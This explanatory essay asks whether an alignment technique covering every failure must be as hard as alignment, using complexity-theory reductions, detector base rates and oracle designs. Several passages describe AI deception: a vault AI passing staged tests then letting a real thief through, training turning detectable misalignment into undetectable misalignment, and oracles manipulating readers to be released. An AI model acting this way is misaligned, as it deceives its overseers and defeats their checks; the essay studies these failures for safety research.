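# Must an alignment technique that covers every failure be as hard as AI alignment itself?

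## What does it mean to call a problem "complete"?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most proposed techniques target one kind of failure, but a few are broader. If developers could make a system honest, or read off what it knows, they would seem to be able to guard against almost anything that could go wrong with it. Some researchers suspect that a technique that broad cannot be much easier than alignment itself. This suspicion resembles the idea of a "complete" problem in theoretical computer science, which is one whose solution would make it possible to solve a whole family of others. The term has an exact meaning in that field, a looser one in artificial intelligence, and a still looser one in alignment.

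### One vault, three failures

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building has more sensors and actuators than its owner could operate, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge predicted footage good or bad, and a model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the model rates highly. Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but the owner can judge the rest only by their predicted footage.

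That arrangement can lead to *specification failure* (also called outer misalignment), in which the objective or feedback used in training rewards something other than what the developers wanted. The judges want the diamond to be safe but reward footage of a diamond, so a plan that swaps in a fake or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief. The obvious remedy is to add cameras that cover each other and have the judges pay closer attention. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but will not rely on it, because sophisticated enough plans might get past every sensor, and because they dislike the idea of the owner having to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

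*Inner misalignment* occurs when training produces a system whose goal differs from the training objective, and it can occur even when the feedback is perfect. Suppose the developers could check where the diamond really is and scored the system on that alone, but in every training run the diamond was safe exactly when the vault door was shut. Training might then produce a system whose goal is to keep the door shut, and it would earn full marks as long as a shut door meant a safe diamond. If a fire then started in the vault and the owner came to carry the diamond out, the system would hold the door closed.

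In *deception*, a system causes its overseers to hold false beliefs, for instance by behaving well only while they test it. Suppose training has given the system a goal its developers would reject, and they test it by staging burglaries with hired actors before they hand over the vault. They would retrain the system if it did poorly, so if it can tell actors from thieves, it serves its goal best by stopping every staged burglary. The owner then concludes that the vault is secure, but the system lets the first real thief take the diamond.

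These kinds of failure overlap. A doctored camera feed is a specification failure, because the judges' feedback favoured it, and it also leaves the owner with a false belief. But a fix for one kind can be useless against another. A technique's *coverage* is the set of failures it would prevent or reveal if it worked as described. Extra cameras cover some kinds of tampering, but they would not have opened the door during the fire.

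### Reductions

A *reduction* is a way to solve one problem using a solution to another, plus some further work.

Suppose a party host has a list of which guests know each other and wants to find a group of a given size who are all strangers to one another. The host has no program for that, but does have one that finds groups in which everybody knows everybody. The host can list every pair of guests who do *not* know each other and give those pairs to the program as if they were the acquaintances.

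Suppose there are four guests, Ann, Bo, Cy and Di. Bo knows the other three, who don't know each other. The original list has the pairs Ann–Bo, Bo–Cy and Bo–Di. The inverted list has Ann–Cy, Ann–Di and Cy–Di. When the program is asked for three mutual acquaintances on the inverted list, it returns Ann, Cy and Di, who are actually strangers to each other.

Inverting is quick, since a party of 100 has only 4,950 pairs to go through, whereas there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten of the guests. So anyone with a fast program for finding acquaintances also has a fast program for finding strangers. Reducing the strangers problem to the acquaintances problem therefore shows that the acquaintances problem is at least as hard as the strangers problem, though it is easy to get this direction backwards. The same trick also works in reverse here, so the two problems are equally hard.

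Computer scientists use reductions to compare a problem with a whole class of problems at once. The best-known class, NP, contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Given ten names, the host can confirm that they are all strangers by looking up 45 pairs. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it with only polynomial further work. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Both party problems are NP-complete when put as yes-or-no questions about whether such a group exists. The halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running, is NP-hard but not NP-complete, since no algorithm solves it.

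Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and researchers have since added thousands. To show that another problem in NP is complete, they can usually reduce a known NP-complete problem to it. This works because two fast conversions in a row make another fast conversion. The combined running time is still bounded by a fixed power of the input size, because a fixed power of a fixed power is a fixed power. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, but no one knows whether such an algorithm exists.

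### "AI-complete"

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at MIT in the 1980s, coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete". Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credits her in a footnote and explains that such a problem is equivalent in difficulty to the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people". Mallery was writing about software for political science. Programs of the day could count the words in a political text but could not tell which way its author leaned. For that, a computer would have to understand the language, a problem Mallery called AI-complete, with a full solution perhaps "quite distant". Even in this early use, the label applied to the full problem, and useful work on smaller versions was still possible. In a second footnote, Mallery expected a series of ever better partial solutions before the full one, with human coders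 having less and less to rewrite into sentences that a machine could parse.

Others used the term more strongly or more casually. Erik Mueller, in a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation, took it to mean that a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the others, which is close to the spirit of NP-completeness. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies *AI-complete* to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence and which are, "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing and using language as well as a human does. Its evidence is that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the task seemed to need. That wording dates from 1991, and the 2003 version changes only the year in brackets. A record of failed attempts is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that other AI problems can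 be reduced to these.

Stuart Shapiro's 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* came closer to giving arguments. It listed natural language, problem solving, knowledge representation with reasoning, and vision as complete problems. It argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. Vision qualified if one took the "interpreting" of images broadly enough. These arguments depend heavily on what "complete" and "broadly enough" mean. A program that reads street signs doesn't need general intelligence, but one that can explain what is happening in any photograph perhaps does. Other writers later added dreaming, working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, and machine translation, which language models now do routinely.

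Several people tried to define the label mathematically. Writing about computer security in 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function giving the right answers, and required that some fraction of humans be able to answer reliably. They counted a problem as hard if no current program reached a given success rate within a given time and the AI community agreed that such a program would be difficult to find. Yampolskiy observed in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) that this makes hardness a matter of consensus among researchers.

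Yampolskiy went further and offered proofs. He defines an AI problem as one that a "Human Oracle" can solve, where the oracle is an imaginary function that can do whatever any human mind can do. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Any problem the oracle can solve can be put to the machine as a question, with the oracle's solution as the expected reply. Question answering also qualifies, because a perfect question-answerer's replies could be used to pass the Turing test. Question answering in turn converts into speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. Chess does not qualify, because a chessboard cannot hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question. He classes programming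 as AI-hard but not AI-complete, because it is not known whether humans can complete some programming assignments, such as "write a program to pass the Turing test".

The later steps in this chain look like proper reductions, but the first is shaky. A machine that passes for an ordinary person does not have to solve what the best minds can solve, since an ordinary person would often reply "I don't know". "Whatever any human mind can do" is also not a mathematical class, because nobody can state its boundary exactly enough to prove that a problem lies outside it. On a generous reading, the argument shows only that any problem can be included in a test that doesn't restrict its questions.

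Mallery's paper cites a formal completeness proof, Chapman's 1985 result that a general form of planning, in which a planner has to find a series of actions that achieves several goals together, is NP-complete. Mallery stressed that Chapman worked from an abstract and general statement of the task. Nobody had such a statement for vision or for understanding language. Despite attempts to formalise "AI-complete", people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem feels, according to LessWrong's *AI complete* entry.

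### "Alignment-complete"

When the analogy is applied to alignment, a technique's *remainder* is the work still needed to reach alignment once researchers have the technique. A technique is *alignment-hard* if alignment reduces to it, meaning that having the technique would leave only a small remainder. It is *alignment-complete* if it is alignment-hard and also reduces to alignment, meaning that researchers could easily obtain it once they had solved alignment.

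Neither term has a founding paper or a settled definition, and few people use them. The older one is "FAI-complete", where FAI stands for Friendly AI, an earlier name for advanced AI with goals that are good for humanity. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* entry, last updated in January 2013, defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. It applies the label to several supposedly safer designs, such as an AI that only answers questions. In a 2012 discussion, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser replied to a critic that the claim about one of these designs was only that it "may be FAI-complete". The critic's main worry was that people switched between narrow and broad definitions of Friendly AI instead of making an argument. That worry is fair, because if "Friendly AI" just means any safe superintelligence, then every design for a safe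 superintelligence is FAI-complete by definition, and calling a design FAI-complete gives no information about how hard it would be to build.

It is also unclear what counts as solving alignment. According to *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the standard "can be quite hazy". Its proposed definition includes being able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent systems. A vault AI that almost never acts, and so never does anything its owner would object to, might meet a standard that required only safety, but it would fail this one. A technique could therefore be alignment-hard under one definition of "alignment" and fall well short of that under another.

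An alignment technique also has no class of problems to be complete for. NP contains infinitely many problems, each with an exact definition, and NP-completeness is a relation to all of them. Alignment is a single research problem, so "alignment-complete" means something like "about as hard as this one other thing". Complexity theory helps little with that comparison, because it measures how the work grows as the input gets bigger, and a research problem that people need to solve once has no input to enlarge. Its difficulty is the effort it takes researchers, and nobody has a unit for that. Estimates of the difficulty of alignment are far apart. *How hard a problem is alignment* starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five labelled grades of difficulty, and treats uncertainty over which grade is right as a major reason why experts disagree widely.

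The weakest part of the analogy is the word "small". Imagine that the vault's owner has an instrument that shows, for any plan, whether the diamond will still be there afterwards. The owner can then easily reject the plans that lose the diamond, but also cares whether the guards get hurt and whether the building is still standing, and someone has to write all of that down. For a vault, the list might take a week. For a system that runs a hospital, writing the list could be most of the alignment problem, even with the same instrument. Small amounts of extra work also don't combine the way polynomial conversions do. If technique A gives B with a little more work, B gives C with a little more, and so on through ten steps, the total may be a great deal of work, and no theorem limits it.

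*The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* looks for a single obstacle behind all the failed approaches to alignment, but cautions that finding a complete problem need not be illuminating, because many problems may be complete "for unclear reasons". Karp's successors didn't need to know why a problem was complete, because they could prove that it was. Alignment has no such proofs, so anyone who calls a technique alignment-hard has to spell out what work would remain once we had the technique, and defend the claim that this work is small.

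## Does covering every failure make a technique as hard as the whole problem?

People usually put the suspicion about broad techniques in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technique covers every failure, by preventing it or revealing it.
2. Developers who had such a technique would need only a little more work to reach alignment.
3. Alignment costs at most as much as the technique plus that extra work.
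4. Alignment is very hard.
5. Therefore the technique is very hard as well.

Premise 3 is almost a matter of arithmetic. The other premises depend on facts about AI systems and on what people mean by "alignment", and most of the argument's problems are in premise 2.

### The cost inequality

Let A be the least work needed to solve alignment, t the work needed to obtain the technique, and r the work that remains after that. One way to solve alignment is to obtain the technique and then do the remaining work, which takes t + r in total. Since A is the least work needed, A ≤ t + r, and so t ≥ A − r.

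Suppose A is 100 units of research effort. If the remainder is 10, the technique takes at least 90 units, nearly as much as alignment. If the remainder is 60, the technique takes at least 40, so it could be less than half as hard as alignment. If the remainder is 100 or more, the inequality gives no positive lower bound on t.

The inequality holds even for a useless technique. Such a technique brings alignment no closer, so its remainder r is the full 100, and the inequality implies only that its difficulty is at least zero. Broad coverage matters here only if it makes r small.

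The inequality also gives only a lower bound on the technique's difficulty. If A is 100 and r is 10, the difficulty might be 90 or it might be 500, since there may be much easier ways to reach alignment than catching every possible failure. The bound also applies to only one technique at a time. If developers combined two partial techniques with a difficulty of 30 each, and the remaining work had a difficulty of 40, neither technique would be nearly as hard as alignment.

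Research effort has no standard unit, so the argument may be easier to make with probabilities. Let p be the chance that researchers obtain the technique in time, and q the chance that they solve alignment once they have it. The chance of alignment is then at least p × q. Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance, and thinks the technique would make success 90% likely, can't consistently give the technique more than about an 11% chance. If they think the technique would make success only 30% likely, they could give it up to about a 33% chance.

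Suppose a team gets the technique working for 20 units, and everyone still agrees that the remainder is 10. Alignment then takes at most 30 units. The figures A = 100, r = 10 and t = 20 can't all be right, but the inequality doesn't show which one is wrong. People who were sure that alignment is hard may decide that the technique doesn't really work or that the remainder is nearer 80, while those who have watched it work may decide that alignment was easier than they had thought.

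The inequality relates the two difficulties but doesn't establish how great either one is, so the claim that alignment is very hard needs its own evidence. If the remainder is small, evidence that honesty, for example, is easy to obtain is equally evidence that alignment is easier than people thought. If a technique is alignment-hard, that is a reason both to expect difficulty in getting it and to want it.

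### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists went through a reversal of this kind in October 2026. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of on/off switches has a setting that meets every condition on a list. Each condition specifies a position for each of three switches and is met if at least one of them is in that position. There are $2^n$ possible settings for n switches. Researchers had found methods faster than trying them all, but the time still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Researchers used ETH to derive lower bounds for many other problems.

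The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported this in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI had announced an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running-time exponent grows like n log log n/√log n, which eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The result also has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

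The improvement is slight. In the best version, the exponent grows like n/√log n. Ignoring constants, that divides the brute-force exponent by 4 when there are 65,536 switches, and by 8 only when there are about 18 quintillion. Yet even this small improvement contradicts ETH.

Two related hypotheses were disproved in the same month, and they show more clearly how an advance on one problem spreads to others. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and researchers widely believed that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 2. All-Pairs Shortest Paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the corresponding belief was that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 3. In a note written about two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP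 and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch explained that he held these beliefs because many people had tried to do better and failed, though he didn't count that as mathematical evidence. He wished there were a theorem like the one that makes 3-SAT complete for all of NP. Some 15 to 20 problems were equivalent to 3SUM, so either all of them had faster algorithms or none did. The common belief was that none did, but all of them do.

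*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains how this happened. Earlier researchers had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks. They wanted to show that the triangle problem was hard, and many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. But the same reductions would also turn a fast algorithm for the triangle problem into fast ones for 3SUM and APSP. Claude found a fast algorithm for the version in which one of the network's three parts is much smaller than the other two, and with small changes most of the known reductions produce networks of that shape. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The advance also led to faster algorithms for other problems, including a way of comparing tree-like structures that biologists use on RNA.

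The reductions also turned 3SUM into a problem about triangles, where an old trick for multiplying matrices could be made to work. Similarly, if alignment reduces to honesty with little left over, researchers can attack alignment by working on honesty, which may be a better approach.

A reduction that adds too many variables can cancel the whole gain, though. Computational Complexity points out that this is why the 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some problems that do get the speed-up, including Independent Set, the party host's problem of finding mutual strangers. But it reports no known speed-up of this kind for a group of problems in which the chosen points must form one connected piece. The natural way to write "connected" in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor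 of log n cancels the speed-up.

Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, ran into the same obstacle when they tried to speed up the simulation of *nondeterministic* machines, idealised computers that guess at each step and succeed if any series of guesses works. For a run of 65,536 steps, the standard reduction produces about 16 times as many variables as steps, again leaving constants aside. The new algorithm divides the exponent by only about 4.5 at that size, so the result is worse than trying every series of guesses. Strassle and Subercaseaux solved this with a different reduction, which cuts the run into short segments and writes a separate problem for each way the machine might move around its memory between segments. Each of these problems is small enough for the new algorithms to give the full saving.

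Their less demanding reduction has a parallel in alignment. An estimate of the remainder is based on the best known way of finishing the job. If someone finds an easier way, the estimate falls, and the technique moves closer to being alignment-hard even though it hasn't changed.

A reduction that makes the input much larger weakens hardness results in the same way. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds many of the old lower bounds on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute. Under that hypothesis, the exponent in 3-SAT's running time must be nearly n. Another problem gets almost the same lower bound on its exponent if the reduction from 3-SAT keeps the size about the same. The bound drops to about the square root of the input size if the reduction squares the size, and to about the cube root if it cubes it. For an input of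 size one million, the three bounds would be roughly 1,000,000, 1,000 and 100. All three are hardness results, but the last is much weaker than the first.

Fortnow adds that if ETH is false, its implications aren't necessarily false. They would lose their support, but some might still be true for other reasons. Likewise, if alignment turned out to have a difficulty of 30 instead of 100, with a remainder of 10, the technique's minimum difficulty would drop from 90 to 20, but its actual difficulty might still be 90.

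### Detecting failures and building a sound system

A technique can cover every failure by revealing them all, even if it prevents none. For example, the vault owner's imaginary instrument shows whether a plan would lose the diamond. The owner still needs a good plan, and if the AI proposes only bad ones, the diamond stays unprotected.

The same goes for whole AI systems. Suppose developers can train many candidates, a few of which are sound, and have a detector that passes every sound candidate and 1% of the unsound ones. That looks like an excellent detector, but how much a pass is worth depends on how common sound candidates are:

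| Sound candidates | Sound ones passed, per million | Unsound ones passed, per million | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

If 1 in 10,000 systems is sound, 99% of the systems that pass are unsound. A perfect detector would remove that error, but developers would still have to train about 10,000 systems for each sound one they found. If their methods never produced a sound system, the search would never succeed.

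This makes it awkward to hold both premise 2 and premise 4. One reason to think alignment is very hard is that sound systems are rare among those anyone knows how to train. But the rarer they are, the more work remains after building a detector. A detector comes close to solving alignment only if sound systems are fairly common and the difficulty is identifying them.

Developers also have to decide how to use a detector. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers pick ideas at random, test each finished model and discard the failures, half of the models that pass will be aligned. If they make passing the test part of the training objective, then according to the post, the figure would probably stay at about 10%,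 because training will turn a detectably misaligned model into an undetectably misaligned one. The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one, but if a poster announces the test first, the person who passes will probably have looked up the answer.

The post acknowledges that testing helps little if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. A commenter objected that the ideas on the list may not succeed or fail independently. Perhaps alignment is easy and most of them work, or it's hard and almost none do.

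In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes the same test at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being aligned. After two failures, a third model that passes has about a 1% chance. Developers who keep going until a model passes will always end up with one, but it will be misaligned 90% of the time, so they have to take earlier failures into account when they judge a model that passes.

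Several detectors might do better than one. Two independent detectors that each pass 1% of unsound systems would together pass one in 10,000, which brings the last row of the table back up to about 50%. But independence is hard to achieve when some unsound systems are deceptive, because a system that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

Developers can also use a detector to improve how they build systems. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that researchers who can detect misalignment can study ways to prevent or remove it, by trying changes and seeing what the detector shows, or even by training against it. This works better with a more robust detector. But a change may remove the sign of misalignment without removing the misalignment itself, and someone with only one detector can't easily tell the difference. *When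 is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validation, argues for training on some of the available measures and holding others back to check the result. This gives researchers some chance of noticing when they have removed only the sign.

All of this reduces the part of the problem that a detector leaves unsolved, but not to near zero, because someone still has to think of changes worth trying.

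### Is checking easier than producing?

How hard it is to get a detector depends partly on whether checking work is easier than doing it, which people have long disagreed about. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, the SmartVault report's first author, to this question. He guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If that were right, people could hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results, and the remainder of the problem would shrink to the work of checking.

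Wentworth thinks checking is often hard, and he cites the objects in his house as evidence. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as the keyboard, the fridge or the flip-flops, and researched it deeply, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, a desk and screen can hold someone's neck at a slightly wrong angle for hours, and by the time it hurts, the cause isn't obvious. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such problems. He expects alignment work done by AI to have flaws that people miss in the same way.

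Some replies dispute his description of Christiano's view. The most common complaint is that he argues against the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano's claim was that checking is easier than producing. It may be hard to find everything wrong with a chair, but testing one by sitting in it is still much easier than building one. On this view, hidden flaws in a fridge are an argument against delegation only if the buyer could have built a better fridge with less effort than it takes to find the flaws.

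Wentworth answers that, for AI risk, one hard-to-check property is enough to block delegation if people need that property to survive the system, so the comparison isn't what matters. That seems right for a high-stakes system, unlike a chair, which a buyer can live with or return if it's uncomfortable.

The often-cited comparison to NP doesn't settle the question, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. One person replying to Wentworth adds that choosing the best fridge for one's long-term values isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can write down what a correct answer would be. A computer can check Anthropic's 3-SAT proof line by line, even though no human found it, because people can state the theorem exactly. No one has an equally exact statement of "this system is aligned" for a computer to check.

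A checker can make its task easier by rejecting anything too obscure. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, but a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. For alignment, one commenter similarly suggests having the AI supply a proof along with its work, and expects this to suit theoretical research better than experiments. This would also shift some of the effort from the checker to the producer, who would have to find work that can be shown to be good.

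Confirming a flaw is also much easier than showing that there isn't one. Searching a large program for security holes is slow, but once someone points one out, others can usually confirm it quickly. AI systems could therefore help a great deal by pointing out each other's mistakes. But confirming a hundred holes doesn't show that there are no more, and a technique that covers every failure has to show that.

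The inequality is consistent with either side of this dispute. If checking is easy, then a detector is easy to build, and either alignment is fairly easy too or the detector leaves most of the work undone. If checking a system is nearly as hard as building a sound one, a reliable detector may be about as hard as alignment, but the reason would be the difficulty of checking rather than the detector's coverage.

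### How much is the whole problem?

So far A has been a single number, but its size depends on what people mean by solving alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a comparatively low bar for solving alignment, based on two goals. *Safety* means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they dominate and humans are sidelined or dead. *Benefits* means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Humanity fails at alignment if it fails on Safety. It avoids the problem if it never builds superintelligent agents. It handles the problem if it builds them without disaster but can safely use them only in limited ways, perhaps for mathematical research. It solves the problem if it builds them, achieves both goals, and becomes able to draw safely on their main abilities.

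A developer could meet this standard without knowing how to make the next, more capable system safe. Its AI wouldn't have to share human values perfectly, and the developer wouldn't have to keep up with a reckless competitor while using its methods. The developer could even solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and lose control soon afterwards because someone else's AI had already gone rogue.

A is lower under Carlsmith's standard, and so is the technique's minimum difficulty. If A is 40 and the remainder is 10, the technique's difficulty is at least 30. It might easily be more than 40, which would make the technique harder than alignment itself, because the standard doesn't require developers to cover every failure. They can limit what a system is able to do, keep the ability to correct it, and accept faults that don't lead to a loss of control.

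To be "alignment-complete", a technique must also be easy to get once alignment is solved. Almost any technique meets this condition here, because someone who has solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense has safe superintelligent help and can ask for the technique. Carlsmith expects people to use such help on the stricter goals, though he allows that the AI might report that it can't find a way to scale further safely. But if most safety techniques are easy to get with that kind of help, meeting this condition doesn't set a technique apart.

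A much stricter standard requires methods to be both competitive and safe in the worst case. Carlsmith calls the competitive part "fully competitive safety", which means developers must be able to keep pace with extremely incautious rivals up to the most capable systems possible. Safety can therefore add almost nothing to the cost. To be safe in the worst case, the methods must work however a model turns out internally. Christiano and colleagues work to roughly this standard in their report on eliciting latent knowledge, where they reject a training strategy if they find one plausible story of how it could fail.

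The detector from the table fares differently under these two standards. If 1 candidate in 100 is sound and the detector is perfect, developers train about 100 systems for each one they can use. A rich and cautious developer with a long lead might accept that, which Carlsmith's standard allows. A developer who has to keep pace with reckless rivals can't spend a hundred times as much as they do. An imperfect detector has another problem, because "passes 1% of unsound systems" is an average over some set of systems, and a worst-case standard has to allow for training that produces exactly the kind that passes.

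*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), looks for a detector that might avoid this weakness. In normal operation, a model predicts sensible camera footage because the cameras record a world that makes sense. When someone tampers with the cameras, the footage makes sense because someone designed it to, so the model's prediction comes from a different internal mechanism. ARC has looked for training strategies that rely only on that difference, without needing examples of every kind of tampering. If such a detector worked, it would cover tampering that no one had thought of. Developers would still need a way to produce good plans at a competitive cost.

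The argument for hardness is strongest for a technique that prevents every failure, even in the worst case, with almost no overhead. Little would then remain except deciding what the system should be for, so t would have to be close to A. But such a technique is defined as doing nearly everything that alignment requires by this standard, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition.

Some people think alignment can never be finished, because they see it as the task of making things go well as humans and machines keep finding new ways to think. They expect each new way of thinking to bring difficulties that no method fixed in advance could handle. It's hard to imagine even a very bright person in 1900 knowing to prepare for the internet, let alone preparing well. Mathematicians used the axiomatic method for about two thousand years before Kurt Gödel and others understood some of the most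 important facts about it.

If that is right, A is infinite, and any technique people could complete leaves an infinite remainder, so no such technique is alignment-hard, however broad. Nor would it cover every failure, because some failures would come from ways of thinking that don't exist yet. People who hold this view still recognise smaller problems that can be finished, such as making one particular system that is smarter than humanity and safe to create. For those problems, A is finite, and how hard a broad technique must be again depends on how much work it leaves.

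## Are oracles, tools and AI researchers as hard to make safe as any other AI?

The earliest completeness claims about AI safety concerned kinds of AI that sounded safer than one acting freely in the world. One kind would only answer questions, another would only display its calculations, and a third would only hold back more advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) argued that making any of these safe would take about as much work as Friendly AI itself. When OpenAI later proposed having AI do alignment research, critics raised a similar objection.

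### Oracles

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle must be FAI-complete if people can ask it "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Anyone who had the oracle could ask for that code and run it, so building the oracle can't be much easier than building Friendly AI.

LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* entry weakens the argument by restating it with the question "What should I do?" A correct answer might help only one person on one occasion. That person would have to keep asking and would never have a design to run, so more work would remain.

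In both versions the answer must be right, and people need grounds to trust it, because nobody could tell by reading a long program whether it always does the right thing. The argument therefore applies to an oracle that answers any question reliably enough for people to stake everything on the answer.

Yudkowsky also thinks a powerful oracle would be dangerous whatever people asked it. It would need goals, though people who propose oracles often assume otherwise. To produce superhuman answers, it would have to choose what information to gather and which lines of thought to pursue, and something would have to direct those choices. If its goal were simply to answer questions, the best outcome by that measure might be a universe full of tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

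Suppose an oracle's designers give it an infinite penalty for affecting the world in any way except through its answers. Even thinking moves electrons, and a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it. Every option therefore carries the infinite penalty, and the rule gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them. The designers meant to penalize only the effects that matter, but to specify those they would have to write down a good deal of what people care about.

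This second argument supports a weaker conclusion. Yudkowsky accepts that someone could build an oracle, but calls getting it to work as its proposers imagine "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". That may still be much less than the whole problem. *Re: Passive AI* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes Michael Wilson, who had taken a middle position in a mailing-list discussion. Wilson thought an oracle looked much easier than any of Yudkowsky's designs but would be "tremendously dangerous" to have around, because anyone who asked it for a plan would be letting it reshape the world through them.

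### Limiting the answers

If plans and code are the problem, people could build an oracle that can't usefully provide them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two such designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of the outputs available to an ordinary oracle would get it released.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a random event hides the answer, and an automated system later scores it against what happened in the world. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. An answer that persuaded readers to release the oracle would earn nothing, because people read answers only when the reward is already set to zero.

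The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, o is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. The score S can be $-(F-o)^2$. If the price is equally likely to be 50 or 70, an answer of 60 loses 100 points on average and an answer of 50 loses 200. The best answer is always the expected value of F, given that nobody reads the answer.

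That last condition matters when predictions affect events. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 made 7.8. The network learned to predict what profits would be if its predictions stayed hidden, so its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

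The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks its answer from a list that people are confident is harmless. With five bits it can choose among 32 answers. Two such oracles could together pick one of 1,024 answers, but two harmless halves might be harmful when combined, so people would have to check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Some questions also need indirect scoring. For example, to find out which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

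Neither kind of oracle can answer Yudkowsky's question, because nobody has an automated test for whether a program always does the right thing, and the code of an AI doesn't fit into five bits. The limits that make these oracles easier to build than Friendly AI also leave most of alignment unsolved, so the completeness argument doesn't apply to them. However, both designs assume that the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. If inner misalignment gave it a longer-term goal, it would again have a reason to manipulate its readers.

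*Provably safe systems* (2023) points to a less severe restriction, which is to accept long answers if they come with proofs that a computer can check. The check works whatever goals the AI that wrote the proof has. AI can already supply important results in this form, such as Anthropic's 3-SAT proof. But somebody has to state the theorem first, and much of theoretical alignment work is finding out what is worth proving. An AI that also suggested the theorems, or the framework for designing the next AI, would regain much of the influence that the restriction was meant to remove.

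### Language models as a test case

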